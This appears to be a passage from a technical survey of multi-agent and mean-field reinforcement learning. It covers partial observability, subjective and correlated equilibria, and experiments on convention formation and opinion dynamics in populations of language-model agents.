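| The learner observes | Others all use the same policy | Others use different policies |
|---|---|---|
| Every player's state | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Its own state and the mean field | Ordinary | Partially observed in general |
| Its own state and a summary of the mean field | Partially observed in general | Partially observed in general |
| Only its own state | Partially observed in general | Partially observed in general |

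The learner can see from the mean field how many players are in each state, but not which ones. If the other players all use the same policy, their identities do not matter, because swapping two of them does not affect what the population will do next.

If the players' policies differ, it matters which player is in which state, even in a game with three players and three states. In one example, player 1 stays in state 1 or 2 once it gets there, while player 2 always moves from state 1 to state 2. The learner is in state 0 and sees one player in each state. If player 2 is the one in state 1, all three players could be in state 2 in the next round. But if the learner also saw one player in each state in the previous round, player 2 must already be in state 2 and player 1 must be staying in state 1, so they cannot all be in state 2 next. The current mean field is the same in both cases, so the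 learner can tell them apart only by remembering the previous round.

A learner that sees only its own state can need memory even if all the others use the same policy. In a second example, players have levels from 1 to 10. In each round a player jumps to level 10 with a small probability and otherwise moves to the population's average level, rounded up. A player at level 10 might drop to level 4 next, but not if it recently dropped to level 5, because the average must already have been above 4 then and it never falls. Each player has to guess the current mean field, so it benefits from remembering such drops.

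Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that when players see the mean field, an exact equilibrium in policies without memory exists for any number of players. It remains an equilibrium from every starting distribution, and no player could gain even by switching to a policy with memory. When players see only a summary of the mean field or only local states, such an equilibrium is not guaranteed, and the game with ten levels has none. An approximate one can still exist if the population is very large, because the mean field then barely changes over the period that matters to a player.

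### Subjective equilibrium

An independent learner runs Q-learning as if its observations were the full state. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that the learner's estimates converge under all four levels of observation if all players keep fixed policies that try every action and the players' states keep mixing. The estimates are correct if the learner sees every player's state, or if it sees the mean field and the others share a policy. In the remaining cases, they are the correct values for a different decision problem from the one the learner faces.

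That other problem depends on the learner's policy, because the learner's actions affect which hidden situations it meets. In an ordinary decision problem, by contrast, Q-learning reaches the same values however the learner explores, as long as it explores enough.

Yongacoglu and colleagues interpret these limiting values as the learner's subjective beliefs. A policy is a subjective ε-best response if, after every observation, its estimated value is within ε of the highest estimated value of any action. If this holds for every player, the policies form a subjective ε-equilibrium. Each player can use its own data to check approximately whether its policy is a subjective ε-best response, but it cannot check for a Nash equilibrium without knowing the game and the other players' policies.

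A satisfied learner can still earn much less than it could. Suppose all the other drivers use road A on odd days and road B on even days, and a learner earns 1 on an empty road and 0 on a crowded one. If it observes nothing before choosing, it earns 1/2 on average on either road. Its estimates for the two roads are therefore equal, so any policy without memory is a subjective best response. A driver who remembered yesterday's reward could find the empty road and earn 1 every day.

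Yongacoglu and colleagues use a learning process meant to reach a subjective equilibrium, in which every player holds its policy fixed for a long phase and estimates how good it is. A satisfied player keeps its policy, and an unsatisfied one sometimes switches to a random alternative. If the players see the mean field and the phases are long enough, the group is eventually in a subjective equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as desired. If the players see less than that, the proof depends on the assumption that a subjective equilibrium exists, and whether one does is an open problem.

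In one simulated epidemic, each of 20 players is in good, medium or bad health and can go out, wait or seek treatment. Each player observes only its own health and whether at least 35% of the players are in bad health. Players with the same observations can face very different risks. For a player in medium health who goes out, the risk of falling into bad health ranges from 17% to 58% when fewer than 35% of the players are in bad health, and from 70% to almost 100% otherwise.

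After five phases of learning, 58% of 250 runs were in a subjective equilibrium, and by the last of the 20 phases, 84% were. On average, 19.75 of the 20 players were satisfied. Many had settled on policies other than the one the researchers considered sensible. The tolerance ε was 5, equivalent to losing 1 in every round, and going out was worth 5. The simulation therefore shows that independent learners can stop changing their policies, but it does not measure how much they lose by seeing so little.

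### Estimating the mean field from a few neighbours

*Partially Observable Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method of Yang and colleagues to learners that see only nearby agents. Each learner maintains a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible mean actions. To form it, the learner starts with a small number for each action and adds the number of visible agents who take that action. If it starts with 1 for attacking and 1 for moving, then sees five agents attack and two move, the totals are 6 and 3, and its expected share of attackers is 67%. The learner then draws several possible mean actions from this distribution and responds to their average.

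The update treats the visible agents as independent draws from the whole population. Neighbours who face the same enemy probably act alike, so they provide less information than the same number of independent agents would. If their actions have a correlation of 0.3, seven neighbours provide only as much information as 2.5 independent ones.

Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned values can be from those in a Nash equilibrium, and describe the two as very close. Part of the bound shrinks as the learner draws more samples. The rest does not shrink, and is at least twice the largest difference in value between two of the learner's own actions, so the bound does not guarantee that the learner prefers the right action.

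The experiments provide better support. In a battle between two teams of 25, a learner saw 6 to 8 of the 50 agents on average. Teams using the new method won more than half of their games against independent learners and against two methods that simply averaged the visible agents' actions. Results were similar in a food-collecting game and a predator-prey game, although training rewards in the predator-prey game did not differ significantly. Independent learners sometimes beat the two averaging methods, so using a poor estimate of the mean field can produce worse play than using no estimate.

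Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also use the random draws to make learners explore more and escape poor solutions. Their comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from this randomness and how much from a better estimate.

### Training with a full view

Cui and colleagues avoid having to estimate the mean field during deployment. In training, a central program uses the mean field to choose one policy per round for all the agents, who apply it to their own observations. After training, the agents can follow the resulting sequence of policies without seeing the mean field.

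They tested this on swarms of 200 agents that had to gather in one place or align their movements. In one task, moving agents saw only the headings of nearby agents relative to their own. Alignment, measured from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, exceeded 0.9 on all the surfaces they tried and was close to 0.99 on a torus. Fixing the sequence of policies in advance gave nearly the same performance as adjusting it to the actual mean field, as the theory predicts for a large population.

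The method's returns were usually only on par with those of two standard algorithms, one of which uses independent learners that never see the mean field, even in training. For these tasks, the method's advantage is its guarantee for large populations.

### Sharing counts between neighbours

Learners can also share what they see. In *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, Benjamin and Abate (2026) place learners on a grid, where each counts the agents in the cells it can see. It passes these counts to its neighbours, adds the counts it receives, and assumes the remaining agents are spread evenly over the cells that nobody has counted.

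Suppose there are 100 agents and ten cells. A learner counts 30 agents in four cells, and a neighbour reports 40 agents in two others. The learner then assumes the remaining 30 agents are spread evenly over the last four cells, 7.5 in each.

The learners share only the counts they observe and estimate the missing ones afterwards, so no learner mistakes another's guesses for observations. When a learner sees particular agents instead of whole cells, each agent has an identifier so that it isn't counted twice. These identifiers provide the record of sources that was missing when several language models reported on the same evidence.

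Benjamin and Abate tested the method in two tasks. Agents had to push an object to the edge of the grid together in one, and stay close together while avoiding a shark in the other. With a single round of communication, learners that estimated the mean field earned almost as much as learners that saw it. They did slightly worse only when pushing the object with a short communication range. This is good evidence that the estimates were adequate for these tasks, though the same result would appear if the policies made little use of the mean field.

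The communicating learners also got much higher returns than independent ones, but this comparison does not isolate the benefit of exchanging counts. The learners also exchanged policies, and each was more likely to adopt a policy with a higher estimated return. On a 100 × 100 grid, where policies did not use the mean field, exchanging policies was enough for learners to agree on a meeting place, while independent learners hardly improved.

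Copying policies also makes the learners' states strongly dependent on one another. Benjamin and Abate prove that communicating learners can outperform a population that receives its policy from one central learner, assuming that the communicating learners all have the same policy after each exchange. The shared policy depends partly on chance, as does the action a matching pair settles on.

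## Coordination that independent policies cannot express

In the cases so far, correlation between agents was a by-product of shared histories, shared shocks or copied policies. In some games, though, agents can do better by coordinating their actions than by using any set of independently randomised policies. A model that assumes a product distribution rules out such coordination.

### Signals in the game of chicken

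Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If both dare, they crash and get 0. This game of chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver always dares and the other always swerves. In the third, each driver dares with probability 1/3, so each gets 4.67 on average and they crash one time in nine.

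Suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only what that driver should do. A driver told to dare knows the other will swerve, and gets 7 by obeying and 6 by swerving. A driver told to swerve knows the other is equally likely to swerve or dare, so swerving yields 4 on average and daring yields 3.5. Neither driver gains by disobeying, they never crash, and each gets 5 on average.

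Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced this idea, now called a correlated equilibrium. A joint distribution P is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent and every pair of its actions a and b,

Σ_s P(a, s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where s runs over the combinations of the other agents' actions. The left-hand side is the agent's average loss from playing b whenever its instruction is a. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which P is a product distribution.

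Under the mediator's scheme, each driver dares a third of the time. Multiplying these marginals gives the mixed Nash equilibrium, so a modeller who assumed independence would predict a payoff of 4.67 and a crash in one encounter out of nine. The mediated payoff is 1/3 higher, which agrees with the formula for the payoff error. The covariance between the drivers' choices to swerve is −1/9, the bracket is 6 − 2 − 7 + 0 = −3, and their product is 1/3.

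The marginals of a correlated equilibrium need not form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the mediator tells both drivers to swerve with probability 1/2 and picks each of the two one-sided outcomes with probability 1/4. This is also a correlated equilibrium, and its average payoff of 5.25 is the highest of any correlated equilibrium in this game. Each driver now dares with probability 1/4. If they chose independently, the expected payoff would be 5.25 for daring and 5 for swerving, so a modeller who assumed independence would wrongly expect them to start daring more often.

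Both schemes require private instructions. If the drivers knew that the mediator had told both to swerve, each would want to dare. With a signal that both can see, such as a traffic light, the drivers can only choose among the Nash equilibria, where the average payoff per driver is at most 4.67.

Agents can sometimes coordinate without a mediator. Campi and Fischer (2020), in *Correlated equilibria and mean field games*, cite Bárány's result that, in games with at least four players, a correlated equilibrium is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium of a longer game in which the players communicate first.

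### Learners without regret

Learners can also reach a correlated equilibrium without communicating, because past play can coordinate them. A learner's internal regret is the most it could have gained, averaged over all rounds, by replacing one action with another wherever it played the first, with the others acting as they did. A learning rule has no internal regret if this quantity falls to zero or below in the long run.

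If P(a, s) is the share of rounds in which the learner played a and the others played s, the average gain from replacing a with b is

Σ_s P(a, s) [u(b, s) − u(a, s)].

If this is at most zero for every learner and every pair of actions, P is a correlated equilibrium. The hard part is finding a learning rule that achieves this no matter how the others behave.

Foster and Vohra showed that play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if learners respond optimally to calibrated forecasts of one another, meaning that events they forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, use a simpler rule called regret matching. A learner that has just played action *a* usually repeats it. It switches to another action *b* only if it would have done better by playing *b* whenever it played *a* in the past, and the probability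 of switching is proportional to the average gain. When everyone follows this rule, the frequencies of joint actions converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability one.

Regret matching requires the learner to know what its other actions would have earned. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell modify it for players who, like Q-learners, know only their own actions and past payoffs.

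Under these results, the long-run distribution can be a product, but it need not be. Suppose two drivers in the game of chicken take turns daring. Neither has any regret, because daring against a driver who swerves yields 7 instead of 6, and swerving against one who dares yields 2 instead of 0. They never crash, and each gets 4.5 on average. A modeller who knew only that each driver dares half the time, and assumed independence, would predict a crash in a quarter of the rounds and an average payoff of 3.75. More data on how often each driver dares would not improve this forecast, because the marginals are already correct.

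The same error can arise when a modeller averages over separate runs. In *MFVFD*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained two learners 50 times on hawk-dove, which has the same structure as chicken. In 24 runs the first learner became the hawk and the second the dove, and in the other 26 they took the opposite roles. Multiplying the marginals would predict two hawks in about a quarter of the runs and two doves in another quarter.

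Many common algorithms guarantee only that external regret vanishes, which means that no single action would have given a higher reward if played in every round. Joint play then approaches the larger set of coarse correlated equilibria. Muller, Elie and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games*, show how much larger this set can be with a population game that has three actions. The reward for B is the share of the population playing B. The reward for A is the share playing A or C, and the reward for C is always 0.05 less than for A. Suppose the whole population plays B together half the time and C together the other half. The average reward is 0.975, while a single agent that always played the same action would get at most 0.5. The agents therefore have no external regret, even though they play C half the time and A would always have given a higher reward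 than C.

If one action is always strictly best, both kinds of equilibrium require everyone to play it. The spontaneous coupling of Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore not a correlated equilibrium, and those learners have regret.

### When a team needs no correlation

Agents with a shared reward and the same information can achieve the highest possible expected reward with independent policies. Their expected reward under any joint distribution is an average over combinations of actions, so it cannot exceed the reward for the best combination. The agents can play that combination with certainty, and deterministic policies are independent. In a task with several rounds, the same argument applies to each situation if the reward includes the value of later rounds.

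Even if teammates see different things, a shared coin does not help unless it carries information about their environment, because the team could work out in advance which side leads to the higher average reward and always act as if the coin had landed that way. In the matching game, for example, a designer can tell both agents to play A. Assuming independence still gives the wrong payoff for a pair that settled on A or B by chance, but it does not limit what the designer can achieve.

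### Teams with an opponent

An opponent can predict a deterministic policy. Suppose two teammates each choose 0 or 1 while an adversary tries to guess their bit. The team wins if the teammates match and the adversary guesses wrong. If both teammates follow the same fair coin flip, which the adversary cannot see, they win half the time.

Suppose the two teammates have no shared coin and choose 1 independently with probabilities p and q. They win with probability pq if the adversary guesses 0, and with probability (1 − p)(1 − q) if it guesses 1. The product of these two probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. The teammates can guarantee 1/4 by each tossing their own fair coin. With k teammates, the best guarantee is 1/2^k, whereas with a shared coin they still win half the time. For ten teammates, that is about 0.1% instead of 50%.

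Von Stengel and Koller introduced the term team-maxmin equilibrium for the best guarantee a team can achieve when its members randomise separately. If each of k teammates has m actions and the team's payoffs are never negative, shared randomness can multiply this guarantee by at most m^(k−1).

To see why, suppose one teammate follows its marginal under the team's best correlated strategy P while the others choose uniformly at random. The probability of any combination of actions is then the first teammate's marginal probability for its action divided by m^(k−1). That marginal probability is at least the combination's probability under P, so the team gets at least 1/m^(k−1) of its payoff under P whatever the adversary does. The guessing game reaches this bound, because 1/2 is 2^(k−1) times 1/2^k.

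### Tasks with several good solutions

Algorithms for cooperative reinforcement learning usually train independent policies so that each agent can later act on its own observations. Such policies can be optimal when the agents share their reward and information, but training may fail to find them if several solutions are equally good. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the XOR game, in which two agents receive 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise.

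If both agents independently choose action 1 with the same probability p, exactly one of them chooses it, and they succeed, with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. If their policies can differ, they can always succeed, even when acting independently. The loss therefore comes from treating the agents as interchangeable. A mean-field model in which everyone independently follows the same policy has the same limit.

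Value decomposition, another common simplification, combines a separate value function for each agent into a value for the team, so that the agents find the best joint action by each maximising their own value. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) defines the team's value as the sum of the individual values. No such sum can match the payoffs of the XOR game, because in any sum Q(1,1) + Q(2,2) equals Q(1,2) + Q(2,1), while in this game the totals are 0 and 2. Adding individual values therefore assumes additive payoffs, for which correlation between the agents' actions does not affect the average payoff.

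Fu and colleagues prove that more flexible ways of combining the values also fail. If agent 1 assigns a higher value to action 1, the method cannot treat (2,1) as optimal. If both agents value their two actions equally, it must treat all four combinations as equally good. The proof does not establish their conclusion that these algorithms fundamentally fail to converge in the XOR game, because a method that undervalues one solution can still choose the other and earn the full reward.

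Their Bridge task provides better evidence of a practical problem. Two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions, so one has to wait. The best possible score is −0.48, which agents with individual policies reached in all three runs. Agents with a shared policy averaged −0.64, and two value-decomposition methods averaged −1.18 and −1.48.

A shared policy can also work if it takes each agent's identity as input. Across ten StarCraft battles, adding the identity raised the median win rate from 35% to 89% in one and from 42% to 84% in another, and changed it by about ten percentage points or less in the other eight.

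Independent policies that always succeed in the XOR game can use only one of its two solutions. To represent both, Fu and colleagues let the agents choose in sequence, with each agent seeing the actions of those before it. The joint policy is then

π(a₁) π(a₂ | a₁) π(a₃ | a₁, a₂) …,

which can represent any joint distribution. They tested this with four agents who each have four actions and receive a reward only if they all choose different ones. Of the 256 combinations, 24 succeed. The sequential policies learned to use all 24, while independent policies settled on one. If the sequential policy uses the 24 solutions equally often, each agent's marginal is uniform. Four agents with these marginals who chose independently would succeed only 9% of the time.

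Using every solution does not increase the reward in a cooperative task, but it can help agents adapt to new partners or avoid being predictable. In one StarCraft battle, the sequential policies also found a tactic that the independent ones did not. Two soldiers stand still and take turns firing, and the enemy, which moves towards whoever attacks it, keeps turning back and forth between them. Independent policies could follow the same plan if the soldiers can see who fired last, so the difference is in what training finds rather than in what the policies can represent. With sequential policies, the agents have to communicate their actions at every step, and they learn more slowly, especially in large groups.

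### Correlation only during training

If good independent policies exist but are hard to find, agents may need correlation only while they learn. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent a policy based on its own observations. During training, an additional network that receives the full state combines these policies into a joint policy, which the agents use to explore. The joint policy's most likely action must consist of each agent's most likely action. After training, the agents act without the network.

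This constraint addresses a problem that arises when agents imitate a joint policy trained with more information than they have. Suppose two agents travel in opposite directions and can each take a short passage or a long one. Each passage has room for two small agents or one big one, and the agents' sizes vary between episodes. A joint policy with access to both sizes sends two small agents through the short passage. If each agent observes only its own size and imitates this policy, a small agent can meet a big one in the short passage and get stuck. The agents should always use different passages, even though this is not the best plan when both are small.

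Li and colleagues compared AgentMixer with six other methods in a more random version of the StarCraft battles. The table gives median win rates. Its independent policies are from MAPPO, a standard algorithm, and its sequential policies are from Fu and colleagues.

| Battle | Independent policies | Sequential policies | Best of the six other methods | AgentMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 51% | 50% | 55% | 68% |
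| Terran, 5 against 5 | 48% | 41% | 63% | 71% |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 48% | 44% | 51% | 66% |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 40% | 36% | 52% | 47% |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 29% | 20% | 46% | 50% |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 38% | 36% | 52% | 52% |

Sequential policies did not beat the independent ones in any battle, so their ability to represent more joint behaviour did not help here. AgentMixer did better than both in all six battles. Li and colleagues prove that its final policies form an approximate correlated equilibrium. Because these policies are independent, this equilibrium is also an approximate Nash equilibrium, and any advantage must come from better training. The comparison does not separate the effect of correlated exploration from the effect of using the full state to choose actions during training.

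### Signals for a whole population

Campi and Fischer introduce correlation into mean-field games by making the population's distribution random, even without common noise. A mediator picks a path for this distribution over time and sends each agent a private recommendation that can depend on the path. They call the result a correlated solution if no agent can gain by departing from its recommendation and agents who follow their recommendations produce the path that the mediator picked.

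In one example, agents are on one of two sides in each of two rounds and prefer to be with the majority. An agent switches sides with probability 1/2 in each round, but can accept a small penalty to reduce this to 1/4. The mediator picks one of four equally likely paths. On each path, one side has 56% of the agents after the first round, and this majority then either grows to 58% or disappears.

The mediator recommends that half the agents pay when it helps them stay with the majority, and they can infer the path from this recommendation. It recommends that the other half never pay, from which they learn nothing about the path. These agents consider either side equally likely to have the majority, so paying is not worth the cost. If the mediator announced the path, they would want to pay too, and the majority would grow beyond the announced size. If a modeller averaged the four paths, the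 population would appear evenly split throughout, and nobody would have a reason to pay.

Muller and colleagues show that a public signal is much more limited. If all agents can see which mix of policies the mediator has picked for the population, that mix must itself be a Nash equilibrium. A public signal can therefore help agents agree on an equilibrium but cannot create a new one. Agreement can still raise payoffs. In the matching game, a public coin toss that selects A or B for everyone gives a payoff of 1, compared with 1/2 for an evenly split population.

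Private signals can produce an equilibrium in a game that has no Nash equilibrium. Muller and colleagues give an example based on rock-paper-scissors. If everyone plays the same action, the usual rules apply, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. As soon as the population plays more than one action, the payoffs jump to 1 for rock, −1 for paper and −3 for scissors. Suppose the mediator recommends paper to everybody half the time, and otherwise recommends paper to half the population and rock to the rest. An agent told to play rock knows that the population is mixed, so rock is its best action. An agent told to play paper assigns probability 2/3 to everyone else playing paper too. All three actions then have an expected payoff of −1/3, so it has no reason to deviate.

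Averaging over the mediator's choices can give a path the population cannot follow. In another of their games, agents go left or right and are safe only if they all make the same choice. A mediator can send everyone left half the time and everyone right the other half. In the average, half the population arrives safely on each side, but a population that split this way would fall into a hole.

Muller and colleagues also prove that averaging is harmless under certain conditions. If rewards are linear in the population distribution, agents do no worse by avoiding the crowd, and the averaged behaviour corresponds to a policy, then that policy is a Nash equilibrium. The averaged behaviour always corresponds to a policy when the population does not affect how agents move between states. Rewards that fall linearly with congestion can meet these conditions, but the matching game does not, because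 its agents gain by joining the majority.

Muller and colleagues prove that three standard learning algorithms approach coarse correlated equilibria without the restrictive conditions usually needed for convergence to a Nash equilibrium. To obtain a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator picks a random moment in the learning process and has the whole population follow the policy from that moment. A modeller who instead averages the mean field over the process may get a distribution that is not an equilibrium.

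Such equilibria also work approximately in finite populations. If rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the population and the mediator chooses among finitely many mixes of policies, an agent in a population of N can gain at most order 1/√N by deviating. With infinitely many possible mixes, Muller and colleagues can prove only a bound of order N^(−1/4), because some recommendations may go to so few agents that their behaviour does not average out. They do not know whether this bound can be improved. With constants set to one, bringing the bound down to 0.1 takes 100 agents in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

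A mediator who controls only the population's overall mix of actions cannot achieve the payoff of 5 in chicken. If drivers from an infinite population meet at random and the mediator varies the share who swerve, two drivers who meet act independently given that share. The covariance between their choices to swerve is therefore the variance of the share, which cannot be negative. Since the bracket for chicken is −3, any variation lowers the average payoff by three times the variance. A driver could avoid this loss by ignoring the mediator and swerving with the average probability, so no correlated equilibrium can include such variation. That leaves only the mixed Nash equilibrium, whose payoff is 4.67. To do better, each pair of drivers needs its own signal, or a shared history that lets the two take turns.

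## Tests in populations of language-model agents

Language-model agents also adapt to one another. Their weights usually stay fixed while they interact, but their answers depend on the messages and results in their memory, so this memory is their state. Researchers can compare a mean-field forecast with a full simulation because they can copy these agents, rerun the same population many times and follow every agent.

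### The naming game

In the naming game, a population tries to agree on a word although its members meet only in pairs. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had language models play a version with two words. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each say one of the words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent starts with an empty memory and remembers the words both players said in up to five of its latest interactions. The prompt contains an instruction to maximise the player's own points but does not mention that the player belongs to a population.

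The four models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and all agents in a population used the same model. They played with 11 pairs of words, such as he/she and old/young. An agent can have any one of 1,365 possible memories. For each memory i, Flint and colleagues extracted the probability q(i) that the model outputs the first word of the pair. They then simulated large populations from the table of these probabilities, without querying the model again. In a check on 64 memories, the table differed significantly from the model's sampled answers in four cases, about as many as chance would produce.

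If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, the mean-field rate equation is

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P(k | i, j),

where P(k | i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. For example, the agent adds a match on the first word to its memory with probability q(i) q(j), and drops its oldest interaction if the memory is full.

The product q(i)q(j) is exact because the two agents answer separately, but the product x_i x_j assumes that the memories of two agents who meet are independent. This assumption is plausible in a large population with random rematching. Avoiding it by tracking pairs of memories would take about 1.9 million numbers.

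### Which word wins

A simpler case shows how a population can settle on a word that its members did not prefer at first. Suppose each agent remembers only its last interaction. After a match it repeats the word, and after a mismatch it says A with probability p. If s is the probability that a randomly chosen agent says A, the rate equation reduces to

ds/dt = (2p − 1) s (1 − s).

With p = 0.55, the population converges on A from any mixed start. A large population still converges on A if agents with an empty memory say A only 40% of the time. Two agents converge on A only 45% of the time, because they often agree on B in the first round. Adding sampling noise to the equation gives a probability of converging on A of roughly 80% for ten agents and over 99% for fifty.

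Flint and colleagues find the same kinds of outcome with real models. Interaction can strengthen the agents' initial preference, create one where they had none, or reverse it. When choosing between "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents prefer "straight", but populations of six or more favour "gay".

With a memory of five interactions, agreement on either word can be stable, since an agent that has matched on B several times may keep saying B after one mismatch. According to the eigenvalues Flint and colleagues report, both conventions are stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. In eight, only one is stable, and in the remaining four, both are unstable or at least one is borderline. Where both are stable, the mean-field forecast depends on the starting point. But all agents start with an empty memory, so the equation still predicts a single winner, which Flint and colleagues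 call the strong word.

In small populations, the first word to gain a lead by chance soon fills most memories, and either word can win within a few rounds. At intermediate sizes, chance and the pull towards the strong word compete, so some runs take much longer than others. Above a threshold, every run that reaches consensus ends on the strong word. This threshold is two agents for Llama with short/tall and about 10,000 for Qwen with Black/White, so the population size needed for the mean-field forecast to hold varies with the model and word pair.

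### Consensus that the forecast rules out

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses a different version, in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker picks a word from its list, and a language model determines whether the listener accepts it. If the listener accepts the word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise the listener adds the word to its list. Let π be the probability of acceptance if the word is already on the listener's list, and φ the probability if it is not.

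When only two words are left, the mean-field equations give a simple condition for consensus. The lead of one word over the other grows at a rate proportional to

R = 3π − 2φ − 1,

so a convention should form if R is positive. Mistral 7B accepts familiar words almost always and unfamiliar ones rarely, which puts R near its maximum of 2. Its populations reached consensus at about the same speed at every sampling temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the temperature lowers π and raises φ, and consensus took about four times as long at the highest temperature as at the lowest. Both results agree with the theory.

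Phi-3 14B does not fit the theory. At the highest temperature, π is about 0.30 and φ is close to zero, so R is about −0.1 and no convention should form, yet populations of 150 agents reached consensus. At the lowest temperature, R is about 1.25, so one should form, but after 175,000 interactions the agents still had more than 30 words each on average. Neither failure is good evidence of correlation between agents, because the theory treats π and φ as constants, although they change during a run, and the condition for two words ignores the long lists that slow Phi-3 down. De Nobili and colleagues also point out that the boundary at R = 0 is sharp only in an infinite population.

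Chance can lead a small population to a consensus that the mean-field equation rules out. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this becomes unlikely as the population grows. For Llama agents choosing between the words "less" and "more", the equation predicts a lasting mixture of both. Yet when any agent can meet any other, 100 agents reach consensus after about 950 rounds on average, but 200 agents need about 189,000.

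### The same agents on a network

Passaro and colleagues also placed the policies of the four models on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In the sparsest networks, each agent meets only four randomly chosen neighbours.

The well-mixed forecast usually predicts the winner correctly. Of the 42 combinations that always reach consensus, 40 have the same usual winner on every network tested. The forecast is less reliable for the time to consensus. Qwen populations took up to 12 times as long as well-mixed ones when each agent had four neighbours, but at most 1.8 times as long when each had 16.

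Both exceptions are GPT-4o populations. With the she/he pair, "she" wins every run in large well-mixed populations. When each agent has four fixed neighbours, "he" wins 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000. The forecast gets worse as the population grows, so chance fluctuations cannot explain the error.

In the Llama runs with old/young, well-mixed populations of 1,000 or more agents never reached consensus, but populations in which each agent had four fixed neighbours always did, even with 100,000 agents. When Passaro and colleagues kept four neighbours per agent but reshuffled all the connections before every interaction, consensus disappeared again. The number of neighbours was the same, so the difference must come from the correlations that build up when the same agents keep meeting. Earlier comparisons of cooperation on networks lacked this reshuffling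 control.

A correction to the forecast has to include the correlation, for example through a pair approximation. Giving every agent its own distribution of memories would not correct it, because if all agents start with an empty memory and have the same number of neighbours, these distributions remain identical and the equations reduce to the well-mixed equation.

The well-mixed model can also overstate how stable a convention is. Passaro and colleagues added agents that always say the losing word and measured how many it takes to overturn the established one. For Phi-4, overturning the strong word takes a median of 29% of a well-mixed population but only 13% if each agent has four neighbours. For Llama, the median is lower in the well-mixed population (24%) than with four neighbours (31%). On a network with a few highly connected agents, the median over all models and words is 16% if the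 added agents occupy random positions and 3% if they occupy the best-connected ones, a difference that a model of interchangeable agents cannot represent.

### Forecasting opinions in groups of 32

Agents in the naming game exchange single words. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, simulated over 10,000 groups whose members send each other short arguments. A typical group has 32 agents with different personas, who vote on a mathematics problem or a political statement and revise their votes over eight rounds. Each connection is friendly or unfriendly, and the prompt labels each message with the type of connection it came from.

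El and colleagues describe the votes with a version of the Ising model, a physicists' model of magnets. Coding the two possible votes as +1 and −1, agent i votes +1 in the next round with probability

σ(g_i + a F_i + b U_i), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

F_i is the sum of the current votes of agent i's friendly contacts, U_i is the same sum for its unfriendly contacts, and g_i is the agent's own leaning, which the model estimates from the persona and the question. The weights a and b measure how strongly each kind of contact pulls the agent towards the contacts' views.

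Agents seldom change their vote, so a rule that always predicts no change would look accurate. El and colleagues therefore average the accuracy over switches and non-switches and over both votes, which gives that rule a score of 50% for one-round forecasts. Their model scores 75% to 86% when it predicts the next round, and 61% to 77% when it predicts all eight rounds from the initial votes. A mean-field rule, in which the group's average vote pulls on every agent, scores 54% to 74% for the next round and 55% to 68% for all eight. The table shows the eight-round forecasts for political statements.

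| Model | Weight of friendly contacts (a) | Weight of unfriendly contacts (b) | Mean-field accuracy | Network model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.00 | −0.47 | 56% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 0.32 | 57% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.76 | −0.01 | 64% | 71% |
| Gemma 3n | 0.99 | 0.20 | 65% | 68% |

The mean-field rule loses more accuracy the more a language model distinguishes between friendly and unfriendly contacts. Unlike the mean-field rule, the network model keeps every agent's current vote and connections, so comparing the two mainly tests whether it matters who listens to whom. The comparison does not isolate correlation, because both models draw each agent's next vote separately.

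Even the better model cannot reliably predict how a particular group will end up. El and colleagues ran each group four times with the same personas, question and network, and the runs often followed different patterns. For example, a group might keep its initial majority in one run and overturn it in another. The model reproduces how common each pattern is, with an average error of about three percentage points for mathematics and five for politics.

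The boundary between order and disorder can be a sharp phase transition in an infinite population, but it is gradual in a group of 32 agents. El and colleagues located it by varying the randomness of the votes in their fitted model and finding the level at which the group's average vote fluctuates most. The real groups were always on the ordered side of this level, which fits the observation that weak opinions harden over the rounds. The model was about as accurate for groups of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These groups differ from the 32-agent groups in both size and composition, so they cannot be used to determine how the boundary moves as a group grows.

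### Mechanisms that stop working in large groups

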